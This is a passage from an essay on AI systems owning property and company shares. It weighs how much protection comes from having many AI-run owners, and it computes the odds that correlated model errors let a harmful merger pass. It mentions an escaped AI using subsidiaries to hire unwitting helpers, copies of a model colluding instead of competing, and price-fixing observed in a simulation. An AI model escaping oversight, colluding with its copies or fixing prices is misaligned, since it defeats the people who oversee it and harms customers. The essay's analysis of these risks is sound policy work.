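Property law is most useful to AI systems between these extremes, which cannot seize much by force but could do a great deal with thousands of willing helpers. An engineer who would refuse to work for an escaped AI system might work for a subsidiary that paid her on time, without learning what ran its parent company. Banks would process the payments and courts would enforce the contracts. A lawful owner gets this help without having to deceive or threaten anyone. But because it depends on this help, banks and courts can still stop it.

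### Many owners and one model

Several AI-run owners might keep each other in check. One could outbid another for a company, vote against its plans or report its crimes. This would work only if the owners judged things differently.

Suppose ten AI-run owners each hold 6 per cent of a company. The directors propose a harmful merger, and each AI system has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. All the other shareholders vote against, so the merger needs the support of nine of the ten AI-run owners. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the merger has about a one in 110 million chance of passing. If all ten use the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten.

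Real owners would probably fall in between, because they would give the model different instructions. A family that needed income might reject a merger that an endowment liked. But different instructions would not remove a blind spot in the model itself, and a faulty update could reach all ten owners on the same day. A developer who discovered the fault could also correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with ten human investment committees.

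Copies might also cooperate deliberately. Salib and Goldstein warn that their case for property rights could fail if an AI system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. A person who trades with an AI system has some protection if she can take her business elsewhere, but not if every alternative is a copy that refuses to compete.

Owners may act alike even if they use different models. Ten owners with shares in every airline would all gain from higher fares, unless they also owned enough of the airlines' customers. Price-fixing in the simulated vending contest shows that such cooperation can happen, but not how common it would be among investors.

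Requiring a company's largest AI-run owners to use models from different developers would reduce the risk of shared mistakes. It would help less if the developers had trained their models on similar data, and it would not remove the owners' shared interest in high prices. Fund managers could start measuring how often models make the same mistake now, by giving several models the ballots from past company meetings, with a different investor's instructions each time.
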